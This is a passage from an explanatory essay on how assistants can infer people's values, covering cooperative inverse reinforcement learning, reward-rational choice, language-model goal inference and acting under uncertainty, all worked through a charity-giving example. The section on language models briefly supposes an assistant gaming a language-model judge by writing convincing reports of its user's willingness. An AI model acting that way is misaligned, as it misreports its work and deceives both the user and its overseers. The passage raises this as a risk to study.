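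We already treat many professionals this way. Nora's accountant needs to know what accountants owe their clients, what they mustn't do for them, and enough about Nora to advise her well. He can do his job without a complete account of what she values. An assistant that manages her donations could follow standards such as asking before it spends more than usual, telling her honestly how well a charity works, and not using a suggested amount to push her into giving more. It could do all this without knowing whether she gives from kindness or vanity.

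This makes the observer's task smaller. A mistake about Nora's motives does less damage if the assistant has to ask her before acting on it. But the standards don't remove the task. To advise her well, the assistant still has to find out what she wants, and it will face the usual difficulties when her choices are inconsistent.

Agreement is also a fact about people, so Kim and colleagues' question arises again. A group can agree on unfair standards, especially if some members have little power to refuse or take no part in the discussion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also need the premise that an agreement has authority when people reach it on fair terms. Many people who disagree about what is valuable could accept that premise, but they would still have to decide what counts as fair, and whether the strangers abroad, whom Nora's assistant may never help, should have a say in its standards.

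## Evidence beyond watching

An assistant that only watches Nora may miss things it could learn in other ways. It could ask her before it spends her money, let her teach it, offer her two plans and see which she picks, or draw on what other people have written about gifts and colleagues. But a lesson or an answer is evidence of what Nora wants only if the assistant assumes something about why she gave it.

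### When Nora is trying to teach

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer normally assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption excludes most of what a good teacher does. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible gives a poor lesson in making it. A teacher would explain the steps, show the learner where the spare coffee is and let him try. They add that when a robot works out that its owner wants coffee, it should aim for her to get what she wants, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

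"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human and a robot. The game has the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but both players choose actions. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. At each step, both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, although the rules don't require either.

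The paper's example uses paperclips and staples, but here we use charities. Nora has two pounds and can give both to a hospital, both to a library, or one to each. A pound for the hospital is worth θ to her and a pound for the library is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Her assistant starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. It watches what she gives, and then gives either 90 pounds to one charity or 50 pounds to each.

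Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers the library. If she thinks only about her own two pounds, she gives both to the library, because that is worth 1.02 to her and splitting them is worth 1. An assistant that expects this of her learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it gives the library 90 pounds, which is worth 45.9 to her. If she splits her two pounds instead, it concludes that she values the charities equally and gives 50 pounds to each, which is worth 50 to her. Splitting therefore loses her 0.02 on her own gift but gains her 4.1 on the assistant's.

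She does best to split her gift whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). If she had no assistant to teach, she would have a reason to split it only if θ were exactly 0.5. The best demonstration can therefore differ from the best performance, even when the assistant expects the best performance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in simulations of a robot that learned from a path across a grid. In one case, a simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was and little else. A teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 sets of rewards, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately from the teacher and then acted on them more successfully. The teacher did best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that assumes perfect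 behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that make the same path best.

Teaching requires new assumptions. Nora has to know her own values, which she doesn't if she is still wondering what she owes to strangers abroad. She also has to know how the assistant will interpret her actions, and the assistant has to detect whether she is teaching. If she gives only to the hospital because its collector was standing by the door, an assistant that treats her gift as a lesson may infer that she meant to exclude the library. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies for two players who can coordinate perfectly in advance, but they acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow her policy.

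Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that also works without assuming the human is perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human still teaches and the robot still treats her actions as lessons. But the robot still needs a model of how people choose, since it must expect people with different values to act differently.

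### Comparisons, corrections and commands

People also give machines information by choosing between two options, pushing a robot's arm aside, giving it an order or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices and interpret them with one formula. The probability that a person gives response c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(b)), summing over every response b she could have given.

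Here r(c) is the average reward of the robot behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks better responses. This applies the noisy rationality model to what she tells the robot as well as to what she does for herself. To use the model, an engineer has to specify what else the person could have done and translate each response into robot behaviour. For an assistant that manages Nora's giving, the translations might look like this.

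| What Nora does | What she could have done | What her response stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | Pick the other | The plan she picked |
| Shows it how to give | Give in any other way | The gifts she made |
| Changes one gift in its plan | Make any other change | Its plan, adjusted to fit the change |
| Switches it off | Leave it running | The gifts it has made so far, and no more |
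| Says "nothing to the library" | Give any other instruction | All plans that obey, equally likely |
| Presses thumbs down | Press thumbs up | The plan she had expected instead |

Suppose the assistant is about to give 100 pounds to a new charity when Nora switches it off. Beforehand, it thought the gift equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to her. With β at 1, she would switch it off with probability 12% if the gift was worth 2 and 88% if it was worth −2, so the assistant should now be 88% sure that the gift was unwelcome, up from 50%. This inference depends on her having had the options the engineer assumed. If she was in a meeting and only wanted the assistant to stop talking, the inference is wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options unstated is risky for this reason.

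The formula also helps with responses that a machine would misread if it took them literally. An assistant that gives nothing to anyone has obeyed the order "nothing to the library", but the formula takes into account that Nora could have said "nothing to anyone" if she had wanted that. Similarly, people tend to reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. If Nora presses thumbs down after a gift of 20 pounds, she may have expected 30, and an assistant that concluded she dislikes giving would learn the opposite of what she meant.

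Even a written objective can serve as evidence in this way. If Nora tells the assistant to give 20 pounds whenever a colleague asks, she is probably thinking of office collections. The assistant can assume that the rule works well for those and stay unsure whether it covers an email from a stranger who claims to be a colleague. This method is called inverse reward design. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments in which it made undesirable behaviour from badly specified rewards less likely.

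An assistant can combine several kinds of response by multiplying their probabilities, as long as they are independent once we know what Nora wants. It can also work out which kind of question it would learn most from. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The researchers also suggest learning from which kind of response a person chooses to give. If Nora could have corrected the assistant's choice of gift but switched the assistant off instead, she probably thought the plan couldn't be fixed.

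All of this evidence still has to be interpreted with a choice model. Nora's double, who hates giving and tends to pick the worse option, would give the same responses as Nora, and engineers rule her out only by assuming that β is positive. They also have to make assumptions about which options Nora saw and what she meant, and these could easily be wrong. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that if the model of the person is wrong, a robot that adapts to her may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

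### Language models as a source of assumptions

Engineers may not have to write down all their assumptions about people. Armstrong, who helped prove that nobody can infer a person's wants from behaviour without normative assumptions, has since proposed that language models could supply those assumptions. These models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about why people do things, so they have absorbed many of the assumptions people share.

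Armstrong tried this with GPT-3, an early language model made by OpenAI. He described Kasparov making a weak chess move against a computer, with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When Armstrong described him making the same move against his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning. Both answers are sensible, but Armstrong had mentioned in the second description that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play, so GPT-3 had little left to infer.

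A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of the model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, but creative and unhelpful ones from the original version. The model's sensible answers about motives may therefore come partly from the people who rated its answers and from OpenAI, which decided what they should reward. If those people all assumed that anyone who gives money must be kind, the model's answers might reflect that assumption.

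Armstrong worried that the model's words might not connect to the world in the right way. A machine might write well about human flourishing and still apply the term to the wrong things. Another reader thought this would hardly be a problem. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs *are* mammals, so a model that learns the pattern learns something about dogs. That is a good reply for a model that only answers questions. Armstrong was more concerned about a powerful system that pursues a goal stated in words, since it can often reach the goal more easily by stretching their meaning. For example, an assistant that scores well whenever a separate language model judges that Nora "gave willingly" may find it easier to write convincing reports of her willingness than to find charities she likes.

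Researchers have since tested how well such models infer people's goals. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model reads a list of moves in a block-stacking puzzle and rates how likely each of several goals is. In one example, the list contained only one move, placing one block on another, and the model rated every goal as equally likely because the move could have been a step towards any of them. In another, the moves put block A on block S and then block C on A, and the model picked the goal that included this stack. These judgements are reasonable, but the puzzle doesn't involve social motives, such as wanting to impress a colleague.

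*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests a system in a somewhat more realistic setting, an apartment. The system combines a language model with inverse planning, the approach behind Baker and colleagues' model of the hungry student. Across 300 scenarios, it inferred what a person was looking for more accurately overall than the other text-based systems tested, especially when the person's beliefs changed during the search.

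In these tests a model reads a description whose writer has already decided what counts as an act. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) instead uses video from wearable cameras. Human raters watched the video and picked the wearer's goal from a list. They were right 97% of the time when the wrong answers were very different from the right one, and 93% when they were similar. The best model scored 91% and 84%. The gap between the model and people was wider for similar goals, which an observer of Nora has to tell apart.

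Asking questions seems to help models learn what someone wants, as it helps people. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot helping a person without knowing what goals she might have. Small language models on their own ranked the right goal first 56% of the time and made about 13 mistakes per interaction. A system that combined a language model with other methods and could ask questions ranked the right goal first 75% to 79% of the time and made three or four mistakes. The questions explain only part of this gain, because the system was already better before it asked any. The person was also simulated, so she had no reason to give a flattering answer, whereas Nora might.

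The test closest to Nora's case is *MotiveBench* (2025), in which a model reads about a character and a situation and picks the most likely of six motives for what the character did. *MotiveBench* shuffles the answers in case a model favours one position. But the most likely motive is only the best guess about someone of that description. If 70% of people who give when a colleague asks want to look generous, a model that gives this answer for all of them will be right 70% of the time, but wrong about Nora if she cares about the recipients. To do better, it needs more information about her.

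Engineers could also skip the inference and ask a model to choose goals on a person's behalf. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where they chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave more like people. The study also tested choosing goals rather than recognising them. Still, its results are a good reason not to treat a model's choice as evidence of what Nora would have chosen.

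### Looking inside the brain

Language models contain a great deal of information about people in general, but they can't reveal a desire that Nora never expresses, whereas brain data might. If something in her stops her envy of her colleague from affecting anything she does or says, a scan could still detect the envy or the process that suppresses it. Brain data could also help distinguish wanting something from liking it.

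But researchers have to interpret the signals. Suppose they scan people who are looking at things they are known to want, and a pattern appears in 90% of those cases and 20% of other cases. They then scan Nora while she imagines the collection failing, and the pattern appears. If they thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance she wanted it to fail, they should now put the chance at a third.

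The researchers identified the pattern from desires that people act on or talk about. To apply it to Nora's envy, they have to assume that a blocked desire produces the same pattern as an ordinary one. They can't check this against her behaviour, because a blocked desire doesn't show there. The pattern may also reflect how much an outcome matters to her. In that case it would appear whether she dreaded the collection failing or hoped for it, and the researchers could mistake loyalty for envy.

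Researchers could test this by comparing scans of people who hope for an outcome with scans of people who dread it. This would make a serious mistake less likely, but they would still have to rely on what those people say and do to decide who was hoping and who was dreading.

### Values that nobody has demonstrated

People also have many values they have never had occasion to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, so nobody could have learned this by watching him. He calls the difficulty of predicting such values the value generalisation problem. This problem gets worse as machines become more powerful, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever faced.

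Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify, for example, uses data on other people's tastes to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. But no such data exist for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster, and de Font-Reaulx thinks many personal situations are too particular for data about other people to help.

De Font-Reaulx argues that we can instead infer some values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. His main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. An observer can infer that she wants the vaccine and, since people normally want it in order to avoid flu, that she wants to avoid flu. An observer who already knows that she wants to avoid flu, and that she believes the vaccine works, can also predict before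 she has done anything that she will want it.

To calculate the value of an outcome o, de Font-Reaulx adds its intrinsic value, r(o), to the difference it makes to other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o,x), summing over the outcomes x that o affects.

In the simplest version,

Impact(o,x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(not x)P(not x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|not o) + V(not x)P(not x|not o)],

where P is the person's own estimate of the probabilities. This simplifies to the difference in value between having x and not having it, multiplied by how much o changes the probability of x. Suppose flu is 100 worse for Miriam than no flu, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 100 × 0.06, or 6. If she knows that she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

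The probabilities must describe what the vaccine would *cause*. If people who get vaccinated also wash their hands more, they will get flu less often even if the vaccine does nothing. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that a full version of the formula should use the probability of flu if someone intervened to vaccinate Miriam.

His method works best for disasters. Nora has never done anything about asteroids, but we can be sure she doesn't want one to destroy her city, because that would destroy almost everything she cares about. A machine that could make this inference would avoid many terrible mistakes.

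It helps much less with final values, because the formula derives the value of means from the value of ends, which the observer has to learn first. Suppose Nora's charity starts protecting a rare beetle that is of no use to anyone. If she cares about the beetle, she cares about it for its own sake, so all of its value to her is in r(o), and the observer can't infer that number from anything else she values. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes the preservation of the tiger, which many people may value in the same way.

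The observer can also divide a value wrongly between the two parts of the formula. If Nora values a gift at 20, she may get all 20 from helping the recipients, or 5 from that and 15 from the act of giving. The total is the same either way, as it was when Nora liked either giving or being thanked. De Font-Reaulx complains that inverse reinforcement learning would treat Miriam as someone who enjoys being vaccinated. That criticism is fair if the observer is careless. A careful observer could find out whether Miriam would still want the vaccine if she were immune, but he wouldn't need the formula to do that.

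False beliefs cause another difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. In his example, someone values smoking only because he falsely believes it hardly affects his health, and it isn't clear whether a machine should help him smoke. The formula's result depends on whose probabilities we use. If Miriam thinks the vaccine would *raise* her risk of flu from 10% to 15%, being vaccinated is worth −5 by her estimates but 6 by the correct ones.

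Most people would want to hear about a mistake like Miriam's, so the assistant could start by telling her. If she doesn't believe it, the assistant has to choose between what she wants now and what she would want if she were better informed. Her behaviour and her other values don't determine which it should choose.

### Systems that learn values from demonstrations

Researchers have recently built systems that try to learn values rather than just rewards. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons in which experts say which of two courses of action serves the value better and by how much. It then estimates from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives to each value.

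They tested it on simulated agents, so they knew the right answers. In one test, drivers chose routes across a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments according to sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). The system learned to choose the same routes as every driver, apart from ties, but it was often wrong about how much weight drivers gave each value.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct on random pairs of routes |
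|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The first driver didn't care about fuel at all, but the system gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The mistake barely matters as long as fast roads save fuel, but if the city opened one through steep hills, where cars burn much more fuel, the system might wrongly predict that this driver would avoid it. In a second test, with simulated firefighters, the two values were easier to tell apart, and the system recovered every weight to within about 0.002.

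These results depend on strong assumptions. The researchers give the system a list of the relevant values and assume that everyone agrees on what each one means. They also assume that an agent adds its values together with fixed weights and chooses the best total, considering anything else only to break ties. Real people may give more weight to other reasons, as when a driver takes the scenic road because her mother lives on it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far the results extend to real data.

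In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. In the other half of the kitchen, a second cook had to walk much further for onions and called for help. The player could pass him an onion but lost time by doing so. The players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

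In the first round, Latino players passed an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group. As expected, the Latino players' function gave more weight to the other cook having an onion. It also favoured more sharing in six new kitchen layouts.

They then applied the two reward functions to a new problem, in which an agent with a larger income repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often, partly because the researchers had decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" was a case of "the other agent has the resource". They didn't test how Latino and White people would behave in the donation task, though they say this would be worth doing. The result is therefore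 evidence that the method can transfer a learned difference to a new setting, but not that the people would behave differently there.

It is also unclear what the reward functions represent. A player may have passed onions because he wanted to help, because the calls for help annoyed him, or because he thought cooperation was the point of the game. The researchers didn't ask about beliefs or intentions, and players lost no money by sharing. Players shared significantly more after a round in which the other cook had helped them. Their values may have changed within minutes, or they may have always valued returning favours. Both explanations are consistent with a reward function that only counts who has an onion.

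An assistant would learn little about one person from even a good estimate for that person's group. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. An assistant that knew all four about Nora would still have to learn most of what it needs from Nora herself.

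### Acting while several explanations remain

An assistant usually has to act before it knows which explanation of Nora's behaviour is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot has finished learning and acts alone, it does best by acting on the average of its remaining hypotheses. For example, if it thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it should act as if θ were 1/6.

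But the assistant can often still learn. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two possibilities. Nora may be forgetful and would be grateful for help with giving, or she may be a pushover who would rather keep her money. The assistant can set up a monthly donation, send her a private reminder, which she can delete, or do nothing.

| | If she is forgetful | If she is a pushover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
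| Monthly donation | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Private reminder | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reminder has the best average, and it is acceptable under both hypotheses if a loss of 1 is acceptable. The assistant could also ask her first, which would subtract 1 for the interruption. If her answer were certain to be right, the assistant would set up the donation half the time and do nothing the other half. The average would then be 5 − 1 = 4, which is higher than the average for sending the reminder straight away.

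But people are often wrong about their own motives. If her answer were right only 80% of the time, the assistant would do best to send the reminder whatever she said, so asking would have interrupted her for nothing. Her response to the reminder is also evidence about her motives. If she gives after reading it alone at home, with no colleague to refuse, she is probably not a pushover.

An assistant that acts on the average across hypotheses can choose differently from one that looks for an action acceptable under every hypothesis. The first may take a drastic step because one unlikely hypothesis makes it look enormously valuable, as the machine did when it showed Nora the advertisement. The second would refuse if a more likely hypothesis implied serious harm. But a single implausible hypothesis can also stop the second assistant from doing anything useful. If its list includes the double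 who hates whatever Nora likes, every plan that helps one of them hurts the other, and only plans that make little difference to either are acceptable, so it has to rule out the double by assumption before it can help Nora.

The assistant can't ask about an explanation it hasn't thought of, either. Suppose Nora gives because the charity once helped her brother, which she doesn't discuss at work. If the assistant asks whether she tends to forget or finds it hard to say no, she may pick one to be polite.
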